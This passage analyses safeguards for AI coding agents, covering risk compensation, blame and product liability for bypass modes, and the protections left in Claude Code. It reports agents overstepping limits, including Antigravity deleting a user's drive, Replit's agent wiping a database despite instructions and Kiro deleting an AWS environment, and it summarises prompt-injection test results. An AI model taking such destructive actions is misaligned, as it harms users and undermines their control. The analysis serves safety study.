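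The research on bicycle helmets is less consistent. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on a helmet for some and on a baseball cap for others. Those with the helmet scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although a helmet couldn't make the laboratory tasks any safer. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. If they are right, feeling protected can lead people to take risks that the equipment doesn't reduce, but the experiment didn't measure whether they have more accidents.

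*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of pooled studies, found little sign that wearing a helmet makes cyclists take more risk on the road. In one analysis it covers, Olivier and Creighton adjusted their estimate of the helmet's benefit for possible risk compensation, and the estimate barely changed. The review also describes how people who choose to wear helmets often ride more safely anyway, so comparing them with other cyclists can hide risk compensation. The same difficulty applies to AI agents.

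### How much extra risk cancels the benefit

Traffic researchers distinguish the safety gain they would expect if nobody changed their behavior from the actual gain. Science Serving Society, a website about traffic safety, gives the actual gain as the expected gain multiplied by (1 + f), where f is a feedback factor. If f is 0, people don't change their behavior. If f is between −1 and 0, they give back part of the gain, and at −1 they give back all of it. If f is below −1, the measure reduces safety.

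The earlier formula for agents works the same way. Among users who have the safeguard on, the expected gain is the catch rate, d. Extra risk-taking, b, reduces that gain by b(1 − d), the part of the added risk that gets past the safeguard, so the benefit is gone when b = d/(1 − d). Coverage doesn't change this point, because if only half the harm arises where the safeguard is on, the gain and the loss are both halved.

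The next table applies the equation to the catch rates from earlier sections. The last column shows how harm among covered users changes if they take 20% more risk, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Safeguard | Catch rate | Extra risk that cancels the benefit | Harm if users take 20% more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts, paid testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 5% | Up 14% |
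| Approval prompts, all paid testers | 13.6% | 16% | Up 4% |
| Automated review, deliberately ambiguous tasks | 19% | 23% | Down 3% |
| Approval prompts, simulated errands | 59.6% | 148% | Down 52% |
| Automated review, the testers' dangerous commands | 89% | 809% | Down 87% |

At a catch rate of 89%, users would have to take about nine times as much risk before they were worse off than with no safeguard.

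Anthropic's change of default replaced one safeguard, approval prompts, with another, automated review. On the testers' commands, approval prompts let through 86.4% of the danger and automated review let through 11%. Users would have to take nearly eight times as much risk under automated review to cancel that advantage. On ambiguous tasks, automated review let through 81%. Nobody has measured how much people answering prompts let through on such tasks, but if it were still 86.4%, about 7% more risk would erase the difference.

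These calculations hold only if the safeguard can catch the kind of risk that users add. Suppose automated review stops 89% of destructive commands but can't detect subtle errors in the code an agent writes, and that the commands and the errors would each cause half the harm without review. The review then prevents 44.5% of the total harm, and an 80% increase in both risks cancels the benefit. If users give the agent harder programming work but no more access, nearly all the added risk may come from errors the review can't detect. Pedestrians were in a similar position in Peltzman's account, since a driver's seat belt doesn't protect them from a faster car.

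### Which safeguards invite compensation

In a 2000 lecture, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund described risk compensation as people "using up" added safety through riskier actions. He said it is likely when people notice the safety measure, are affected by it, have a motive to change their behavior, and are free to do so. These four conditions apply quite differently to approval prompts, sandboxes and automated review.

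Approval prompts are the easiest safeguard to notice, since they interrupt the work. A sandbox may go unnoticed until it blocks something. Users notice automated review mostly because the prompts have stopped, though they sometimes see it block an action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published about three of its customers, reports that roughly 10% of session records at the software company Gusto included a block. A user who sees the classifier stop something every tenth session is regularly reminded of being protected.

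A safeguard can affect users by changing how the work goes or how dangerous it feels. Gibson and Crooks wrote in 1938, in a passage quoted by Vrolix, that a driver with better brakes soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps only the same relative margin. Automated review and sandboxes that reduce the number of approval prompts are rather like better brakes, because they let people work faster while feeling safe. Approval prompts slow the work down, but they might still lead users to give vague instructions if they expect the agent to ask before doing anything serious.

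Nearly everyone who uses an agent wants to finish more work with less effort, so the motive to take more risk is about the same under any safeguard, but the opportunity differs. An agent that stops to ask for approval can't finish a long job while its user is asleep, so approval prompts limit one of the most tempting ways to take more risk.

Users also control much of their own exposure to risk. They choose the task, the accounts the agent can use, how many agents run at once and how closely to watch them. A sandbox restricts some of these choices, at least until the user widens its limits, and so do rules that no one can override in the moment. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use auto mode, but their settings always block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything inside it.

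By Hedlund's conditions, automated review is the most likely of the three safeguards to make people take more risks. But if its catch rate is anywhere near 89%, it also protects users the most, so they would have to take far more risks to cancel the benefit. Approval prompts are less likely to encourage risk-taking, but their catch rate is only 13.6%, so even a small increase in risk-taking could cancel their benefit.

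### What is known about people using agents

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly tests risk compensation with AI agents. Such an experiment would randomly assign people to different safeguards, let them choose what to delegate, and measure how dangerous their choices were. Yan's experiment doesn't test this, because every participant supervised the same scripted actions and couldn't give the agent riskier work.

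*Let the Agent Do It?* gives some indirect evidence that safeguards make users take more risk. In its survey, 82.2% of practitioners said they grant permissions more readily when the agent works in an isolated environment. Risk compensation predicts this behavior, which may be sensible. If a sandbox removes 90% of the possible harm and its user grants twice as many risky permissions, 20% of the original harm remains. The survey doesn't show how much more people allow, or whether their sandboxes are as secure as they think.

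Anthropic reports that among business customers who have adopted auto mode, the people who use it "ship about 25% more" pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Anthropic presents this as a benefit of fewer interruptions. It doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after they switched, so the difference may arise because the most productive programmers adopted auto mode first. The count would also rise if users split the same work into smaller pull requests.

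Even if auto mode did cause the increase, users may be doing more work without taking more risk per task. Suppose each of 100 pull requests carries one unit of potential harm, and auto mode raises the number to 125 without changing the kind of work. Potential harm rises by 25%, but each pull request is as safe as before. A safeguard that catches 89% of the harm would let through fewer than 14 of the 125 units. One that catches 13.6% would let through 108, more than the 100 units that the original workload would have caused with no safeguard. The extra work therefore belongs in b when measuring total harm, but not when measuring harm per finished task. We can't tell from the 25% increase whether users also began giving agents more dangerous tasks.

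Vorwerck's interviews suggest that some people watch their agents less. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. One night, an agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. A manager at the health company Garner Health said that employees no longer "have to monitor their agents for hours on end". Across Claude Code, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, though removing the prompts was bound to increase that time.

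The same people keep tighter control over work they consider dangerous. Zhou switches back to manual approval when the agent comments on a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks every action himself when an agent works on live systems. Garner's manager has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These examples come from satisfied customers in the seller's own publicity, so they aren't evidence of what users typically do. But they show that one person may take more risk on routine tasks without taking more on the tasks that could do the most damage. If so, b would be small when measured by harm.

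Anthropic or OpenAI could measure b fairly directly by randomly assigning new accounts to approval prompts or automated review. They would also run the reviewing model silently on the approval-prompt group and record what it would have blocked. If agents in the automated-review group attempted more dangerous actions per task, including attempts that were blocked, that would be evidence of risk compensation. Weighting the actions by severity would show whether the increase mattered.

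### People who take more care without protection

Road users can also respond to danger by slowing down or paying more attention, which Bjoernskau calls "safety compensation" in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*. The Swedish drivers of 1967 may have done this. A programmer who turns off approval prompts might likewise move the agent into a container, back up the files first or watch the screen more closely.

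The more harm the prompts caught, the more the precautions must prevent to make up for their absence. If the prompts caught 13.6% of the harm, any precaution that cuts harm by more than that leaves the user better off. Running the agent on a machine with nothing valuable on it easily does so. Someone who turns off a safeguard that catches 89% would have to cut harm by 89% in some other way to be equally safe, and glancing at the screen occasionally would not be enough.

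Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, but the survey by Wu and colleagues found no link between giving agents more freedom and using more safeguards, so Willison's containers may be an exception. Extra care can also fade. If Swedish drivers relaxed within a year, a programmer who watches closely during the first week in bypass mode may no longer do so by the third month. A container is a better substitute than vigilance because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

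### A safeguard that postpones a worse failure

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could make a disaster worse by delaying it. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk, she would climb higher before falling, and the fall would kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

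Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power AI is expected to have reached at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt ordinary precautions, such as door locks and aircraft maintenance checklists, because these don't obviously make later failures more dangerous.

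They consider three kinds of reply. An optimist denies that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Against this optimism, they argue that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough.

Others reply that safeguards shouldn't be judged by the size of the first failure. If a terrorist will attack a town and a city whatever anyone does, preventing an earlier attack on a village means the first attack that happens is larger, but it is still right to save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept the example but doubt that AI resembles it, because preventing early accidents may change whether and when later ones happen.

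The remaining reply is to limit the damage from a fall instead of preventing it, as a net under the climber would. *AI Safety* objects that mitigation is fallible too and may itself delay failure, but concedes that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because the climber can grab one on the way down. A commenter on the forum LessWrong who had skimmed the paper objected that it overlooks the central safety measure many people call for, which is to stop climbing.

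A small version of the argument can apply to a user who gives an agent more access after every month without an accident, though the argument wasn't written about approval prompts. Suppose an agent attempts one dangerous action a month. One user has no safeguard and keeps the agent's access narrow, so each accident takes up an hour of their time. Another user widens the access every month and has a safeguard that catches 89% of the dangerous actions. An accident would take up one hour of this user's time in the first month, two in the second and so on. The second user's first accident comes in the ninth month on average and takes up about nine hours.

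Over those nine months the second user can expect to lose about five hours in total, while the first loses nine, even though the safeguard looks harmful if judged by the first accident alone. The second user's total doesn't overtake the first's until the eighteenth month. For most users the total matters more, because they can recover from an accident. The first failure matters more when nobody could recover from it, which is the case the philosophers had in mind.

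The second user in the example ends up worse off only because the agent's access keeps growing. A sandbox with fixed limits would cap the damage from an accident, however long the quiet period before it, so the second premise would no longer hold.

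## Who is to blame when the user turned the safeguard off

A user who switches off the prompts and then loses a drive will probably hear that it was their own fault. "Fault" can mean that they caused the loss, that they deserve blame for it or that they should pay for it, and one of these can be true without the others.

### Cause, blame and compensation

Turning off a prompt contributes to an accident only if the prompt would have prevented it. If a user would have caught no more than Anthropic's paid testers did, about six in seven of these accidents would have happened even with the prompts on. Automated review blocked most of the commands those testers saw, so it would usually have protected a user who turned it off and then ran into one of them. The decision to switch off a safeguard is therefore responsible for more of the harm when the safeguard is more effective.

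Blame depends on how people acted, given what they could have known. Running an unsupervised agent on a hospital's records is reckless even if nothing goes wrong. If an agent runs in a container with only public code and still causes damage in a way nobody foresaw, the person who ran it may be blameless.

People can also owe compensation without deserving blame. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, and the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it took reasonable care.

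### The argument that opting out transfers responsibility

One could argue that a user who turns off a safeguard takes over responsibility for whatever the agent does next. This argument applies if the vendor warned the user that the agent would act without asking, and the user chose that setting freely, had a workable alternative and benefited from the faster work.

The argument is strongest for an expert such as Willison. If he ignored his own advice about isolation and lost his files, it would be hard to explain why Anthropic should compensate him. For most users, at least one of the argument's premises is weaker.

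The warning may not give users enough information. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` makes the danger plainer than Codex's `--yolo`, and Google's name for a similar setting, Turbo, suggests only speed. But even from "dangerously," people can't tell whether they risk a broken test or an empty drive. To accept a risk knowingly, they need some idea of what could happen and how often. Vendors are in the best position to know how often, but Anthropic's comparison of harm left out bypass mode. In the vendors' defense, no warning could list every accident, and a professional programmer can work out that an agent free to run any command might delete things, though an accountant trying an agent for the first time may not.

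Leaving the safeguard on may not be workable. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that a single task, such as reorganizing a program's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts. If a task brings 40 prompts and each takes 15 seconds, the user spends ten minutes answering them. A vendor that makes the safe option this tedious is partly responsible when people abandon it. Claude Code users who turn off every check have less of an excuse now that the default is automated review, which rarely interrupts them.

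Sometimes the user didn't choose to turn the safeguard off. An employer can write the script that launches an agent in bypass mode, or set deadlines that nobody could meet while answering every approval prompt. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use for the company's coding agent and tracked adoption closely. Such a goal pressures engineers who would rather work without an agent to use one, though they can still supervise it.

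Even a fully informed user can accept risks only for themselves, not for a customer whose records the agent publishes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Like the customer whose records are published, the passenger had no say in how the business set up its software, although his case concerned bad information rather than an agent's actions.

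Both the user and the vendor benefit when agents run for hours without stopping. The user's work gets done faster, and the vendor can sell more usage. If benefiting is a reason to bear the cost of accidents, it applies to both.

The argument therefore works best for losses that fall on the user, when that user understood the risk and had a decent alternative. It also covers only the kind of risk the user accepted. Someone who turns off prompts accepts that nobody will check the agent's commands, but doesn't necessarily accept the risk that the agent will mistake a drive for a folder.

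### The moral crumple zone

People can also be blamed for accidents they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the readings they relied on misled them. Managers had also put off fixing a pipe that had been clogging for weeks. Newspapers reported that human error was the main cause. Elish agrees that the operators made serious mistakes, but argues that this account leaves out the designers and managers who made those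 mistakes likely.

Not every accident with automation follows this pattern. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technician running the machine could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had studied the causes for months before the public heard about the accidents. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a well-publicized accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

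A user who approved a dangerous prompt often fits Elish's description well. Elish discusses a 2015 Tesla proposal under which the car would change lanes by itself once the driver approved the move with the turn signal. An approval prompt similarly records a human decision while the agent does most of the work. A user who can't understand the fortieth command of the afternoon can refuse it, but has little chance of judging well whether to do so. The description fits less well if the user clicked yes on a plainly worded prompt such as "Delete all files on drive D".

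A user who turned the prompts off had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because the user chose the setting. It is fair to blame them for that choice. But they didn't choose the command the agent ran, and if the agent made an elementary error, blaming the user for the whole accident would protect the product in the way Elish describes.

The description fits best when someone else switched off the safeguard. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car was a Volvo whose automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, and the software failed to recognize the pedestrian. The safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. An employee who has to run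 an agent in a mode the employer chose could be in a similar position.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many AI safety methods end up "laundering responsibility for safety" to frontline developers and consumers. They recommend assuming that the people running a system made the best judgments they could with the information they had. This assumption is a good starting point for finding out why an accident happened, but as a rule about blame it would excuse the vendor's engineers as readily as the user.

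### The outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times story summarized by The Standard. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. One said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

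In a rebuttal, Amazon attributed the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action, and that users configure what it may do.

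In its public statement, Amazon doesn't say whether the engineer approved the deletion or had set Kiro to act without asking, so the accident may not have involved a switched-off prompt. Amazon says the safeguard that failed was the access controls, which allowed more than they should have.

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Any tool with that access could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't rule out the agent's choice as a cause. A person with the same access might have chosen a less drastic repair. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statement includes no accident rates that would let outsiders check.

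Even if Amazon is right to blame the user, that user was an Amazon engineer using an Amazon product with access the company's systems allowed. AWS customers have little reason to care whether the engineer or the agent made the mistake, since Amazon is responsible to them either way. The distinction matters more for Kiro's reputation, because Amazon sells the agent to other companies.

After the incidents, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools had reportedly been running with operator-level permissions and no such review. This change to Amazon's own process suggests that one engineer's error does not fully explain the incidents.

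Whether there was a second outage is also disputed. The Financial Times reported at least two, and The Decoder reports that Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools, was also involved. In its published statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something went wrong internally without disrupting an AWS service.

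Broad access also played a part when Replit's agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* attributes the loss to a sandbox configuration that let the agent change live data during development work. Amazon called a similar problem user error, but that label would make little sense for Lemkin, who had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing.

### A drive wiped in Turbo mode

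Tassos M., a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, was using Google's coding agent Antigravity to build an app that would sort his photographs by rating. On November 27, 2025, the agent reportedly ran `rmdir /s /q d:\` while trying to clear the project's cache of temporary files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. That command deletes everything on the D drive without asking for confirmation. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the files bypassed the Recycle Bin, but Tassos had backed up most of them on another drive.

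The user had turned on Turbo mode. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* describes three options for terminal commands. With Off, the agent runs only the commands on the user's list of approved commands. With Auto, the agent decides which commands to run without asking. With Turbo, it runs every command except those on the user's list of blocked commands.

At launch, Antigravity's default doesn't appear to have required the user to approve every command. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reports that default settings let the agent execute commands automatically, which is closest to Auto. If Auto was the default, Turbo removed the agent's own check. An agent that treated the command as clearing a cache might have classed it as safe, so the default might not have saved the drive.

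Google's documentation also says that, by default, the agent can reach only files in the current project and in Antigravity's own folder. Either Tassos had widened that access, or the limit didn't stop a terminal command from deleting the rest of the drive.

Google told The Register that it took such issues seriously and was investigating. Tassos said responsibility was shared between the user who trusted the tool and the maker who built it with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". When people on Reddit blamed him for choosing Turbo, he replied that if such a mistake was possible, "the only option should be OFF", according to PiunikaWeb (2025). His view that responsibility is shared is easier to defend, since removing Turbo would also take it away from people who run the agent where it can do little harm.

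The public evidence is mainly his own account and a video of his console. He also posted the agent's reply, in which it apologized and called the deletion "a critical failure on my part". The reply shouldn't count as an independent finding of fault, because a language model can write a fluent confession without accurately describing what went wrong.

If Tassos's account is right, he chose the setting, had other options and gained from the speed. The case for blaming him is weakest on whether he was warned. He told The Register that he wasn't a developer and knew only a little web programming, and Windows Central notes that Google advertised Antigravity as "built for user trust", including for hobbyists. The name Turbo gave such a person little warning that he could lose a drive. A command that empties an entire drive is also one of the easier dangers for a program to recognize. Claude Code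 asks before deleting the user's home directory even in bypass mode. Tassos deserves some blame for trusting the agent with a drive full of files, but Google had a simple way to prevent this accident.

### Missing guards in New York law

New York's highest court has decided several cases about injuries from machines without a safety device. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a school bus driver was struck by a bus that a colleague was reversing in their employer's yard, and she sued the manufacturer. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded whenever the bus reversed, but the employer had declined it because the alarms would be noisy and the yard was in a residential area. The employer told drivers to use the horn instead.

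The court ruled for the maker. It held that a product without an optional safety device isn't defective if three conditions hold:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and knows that the device is available.
2. The product isn't unreasonably dangerous without the device in some normal circumstances of use.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the risks and benefits of going without it in the way the buyer plans to use the product.

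A software company that runs agents in containers could meet all three. Tassos probably wouldn't meet the first, and a vendor would struggle to argue that he was better placed than Google to judge the risk of Turbo. The decision is worse for third parties. The injured driver hadn't declined the alarm herself, but her employer's informed choice still defeated her claim that the bus was defective without it.

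Courts treat a guard that someone removed differently from one that the buyer declined. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and the court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for injuries caused by the alteration. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard continue. A manufacturer may be liable if it purposely made the product usable without the safety feature. Bypass mode is more like the removable guard, since the vendor designed the setting and the user doesn't have to tamper with anything.

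*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) adds a duty to warn. A teenager lost a hand in a meat grinder at the grocery store where he worked. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but the guard was missing by the time of the accident, and the machine carried no warning against using it unguarded. Hobart knew that many buyers removed the guards, and began adding such warnings a year after it made this grinder. The court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even when someone else's alteration rules out a claim about the design. It added that people who help remove a safety device with an obvious purpose may have no such claim, because they would have learned nothing from a warning.

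A federal appeals court then upheld the verdict against Hobart. The jury had assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store, and after a further trial about Liriano's own conduct, jurors assigned a third to him. The appeals court reasoned that a warning can point out that a safer way of working exists, as well as point out a danger. A good warning about bypass mode would likewise name the sandbox or automated review as an alternative.

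Under these rules, a programmer who types a flag containing the word "dangerously" would have trouble claiming that nobody warned them. An employee who runs a script that already contains the flag is more like Liriano, who worked with a machine that someone else had left unguarded.

But these cases involved physical injuries from machines. American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, and many agent accidents cost people only money or data. Courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let some product liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, but that ruling didn't concern an agent's actions or a safeguard the user had switched off.

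### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for certain kinds of harm caused by its defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. According to the directive's explanatory text, warnings alone don't make an otherwise defective product safe.

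If a defect and the injured person's own fault both contributed to the harm, a court can reduce or refuse compensation, so a user who turned off the safeguard might recover only part of the loss. But the manufacturer's liability to an injured person doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed. If a defect in the agent and a user running the agent in bypass mode together injured a bystander, the bystander could still claim the full amount from the manufacturer. In *Scarangella*, by contrast, the injured person had no design claim against the maker over the missing alarm because of someone else's decision.

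The directive would cover only a small part of the harm that coding agents do. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Data used for professional purposes is excluded, even if the owner also uses it privately, so a programmer who lost an employer's database would get nothing. If Tassos's accident happened with a version first marketed in 2027, he could claim for family photographs but not for pictures he used in his work. He could claim little for files he could restore from a backup for free. Leaked data falls mainly under data protection law.

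### What vendors' terms say, and what courts haven't decided

Vendors also use contracts to limit what they owe. Claude Code's warning asks the user to accept responsibility for what happens in bypass mode. OpenAI's general consumer terms that took effect in December 2024 told users to check the output and use human review where appropriate, and capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Under that cap, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year and lost data worth $50,000 could recover at most $240.

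Such terms can't take away the rights of a third party who never accepted them. In the European Union, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability under the directive. Other consumer protection laws may also override parts of these contracts. Accepting a warning is therefore evidence that the user knew about a risk, but it doesn't settle who must pay for every resulting loss.

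No court appears to have decided whether a built-in bypass mode counts as an optional safety device that the user declined, a removed guard, or part of a defective design. Courts also appear not to have decided whether users are at fault for approving a command by reflex when the prompt was hard to understand. A court hearing such a case would also have to decide how far an employer's settings reduce an employee's responsibility, and whether a maker is liable when an agent does something its user didn't request and couldn't easily have foreseen.

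### Whether an off switch lets vendors neglect bad prompts

An off switch may weaken a vendor's reason to improve its prompts. Users who find the prompts unbearable can turn them off instead of complaining or leaving for a competitor. If an accident follows, the vendor can call it user error. A vendor that had to pay for more of the damage would have a stronger reason to write clearer prompts and ask fewer questions.

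An off switch does not seem to make vendors stop caring, since they have spent heavily on alternatives such as automated review and sandboxes. Google's tutorial for Antigravity's code editor, *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, also now tells new users to choose "Review-driven development". In the newer standalone app, Google lets users decide for each project whether to review all terminal commands and file accesses beforehand.

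But replacing approval prompts doesn't improve them, and vendors have a commercial reason to replace them anyway, since agents get more done when they don't stop to ask. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security* still used approval prompts, and people who rely on those prompts gain little when a competing vendor builds a better classifier.

Some replacements also started out weak. The blogger DeepakNess reported that when Google added a sandbox for Antigravity's terminal commands, it was off by default and worked only on macOS, so it wouldn't have helped Tassos, who used Windows. DeepakNess turned it on, but it kept prompting him to run the same repair command, so he turned it off. In July 2026 a user posted *CRITICAL BUG* on Google's developer forum, reporting that Antigravity had wiped the C drive of a Windows laptop. Nobody has verified the report,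 but if it is accurate, Google still hadn't reliably prevented the kind of deletion Tassos had described eight months earlier.

The record therefore supports the narrower criticism that vendors invest in safeguards when prompts slow down their products, but show less sign of fixing dangers that don't drive customers away. Making vendors pay for every accident in bypass mode could push them to remove the mode even for people who use it safely in containers. Dividing the cost, as the jurors did in *Liriano*, would give both sides a reason to be careful. The vendor would pay for errors it could have blocked at little expense, and users would still bear part of the loss when they knowingly left valuable files within the agent's reach.

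## What still protects users after they switch prompts off

By Tassos M.'s account, nothing stopped Antigravity's agent from emptying his D drive in Turbo mode. Other off switches leave more protection in place.

### How off switches differ

Off switches differ in how much they disable, how long they last, how much effort they take, who controls them and what stays on afterwards. The table compares four ways to reduce prompts in Claude Code, based on Anthropic's documentation.

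| Switch | What it disables | How long it lasts | Effort | Who controls it | What stays on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't ask again" on a command | Prompts for matching commands | Until someone deletes the rule | One click | The user | Prompts for everything else |
| Accept-edits mode | Prompts for edits and common file commands in the project | The session, or longer if saved as the default | One keystroke from Manual mode | The user | Prompts for most other actions |
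| Auto mode | Most prompts | The same | None for most new users | The user, unless an administrator forbids it | Automated review |
| Bypass mode | Nearly all prompts, and automated review | The same | A setting at launch, plus a warning the first time | The user, unless an administrator forbids it | A few rules and prompts |

Users can switch off prompts without giving an agent more freedom. Claude Code has a "don't ask" mode, which refuses nearly every action that would otherwise bring up a prompt, so the agent can do little beyond what someone approved in advance.

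A setting that switches prompts off can also disable other protections. Claude Code's plan mode normally blocks the agent from editing files while it drafts a plan. If the user started a terminal session with bypass mode available, those blocks don't apply, even in plan mode. The agent still has instructions not to edit, but the program no longer enforces them.

Permissions often outlast the reason for granting them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that clicks on "always allow" keep widening what an agent may do, and that none of the 21 products it examined offers a principled way to narrow it again. Auto mode avoids this problem for some approvals. If the classifier blocks a destructive action and the user then allows it in the conversation, the approval normally covers only that action, so the classifier blocks the next one like it.

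Safeguards should be harder to switch off when doing so is more dangerous. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to start in bypass mode under an account with full control of the machine, unless it detects a sandbox. The user then has to isolate the agent or run it with fewer rights, either of which limits the damage it can do.

Employers can keep some control. An employee can add to the company's list of actions for the classifier to block but can't delete the company's entries. But an exception the employee writes can override some of those entries, so Anthropic tells companies to use deny rules in managed settings, which employees can't override, for actions that must never run.

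### What remains in Claude Code

Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let any code run, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Narrow rules stay in force, and one might let through a harmful variation of a harmless command. Cautious users can have the classifier check nearly every shell command instead.

Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and users can't change these thresholds. Approving the pending action resumes auto mode. An agent that keeps attempting blocked actions may have misread the task, be following planted instructions, or be doing legitimate work that the classifier lacks the information to recognize, so it makes sense to involve a person. In a scripted run, where nobody can respond, the agent continues without running the action.

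Users can override many of the classifier's blocks by naming the exact action they want, but Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, whatever the user writes. To do that, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Most of these protections disappear in bypass mode.

| Protection in Claude Code | Auto mode | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
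| Automated review | On | Gone |
| Return to manual approval after repeated blocks | On | Gone |
| Ban on actions that automated review never approves | On | Gone, unless a deny rule covers them |
| Check on changes to the agent's own settings and similar files | By the classifier | Gone |
| Deny rules, including an administrator's | On | On |
| Rules that always require a prompt for a named action | On | On |
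| Prompt before deleting a home directory or whole drive | On | On, but the user can turn it off |
| Sandbox, if someone set one up | On | On, but a command can rerun outside it without a prompt unless a stricter setting prevents this |

Much of the protection that remains in bypass mode exists only if someone set it up beforehand. A user with no deny rules and no sandbox keeps little more than the deletion prompt. That prompt suits people who leave an agent unattended, because if nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind without asking. But it recognizes only some dangerous deletions, so the prompt can't replace a sandbox or a backup.

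The model's training also offers some protection against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. On average, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in bypass mode, and none succeeded in auto mode. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, at 19.03% in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% under its automated review.

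Anthropic paid for this comparison, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time the results came out. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, so attacks tuned on a current one might succeed more often. The test did not measure overreach, which can happen without any attacker.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

A sandbox can protect a user who no longer answers prompts, and it also reduces prompts for everyone else. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It didn't say how many employees or sessions it had measured, and its employees may work differently from its customers.

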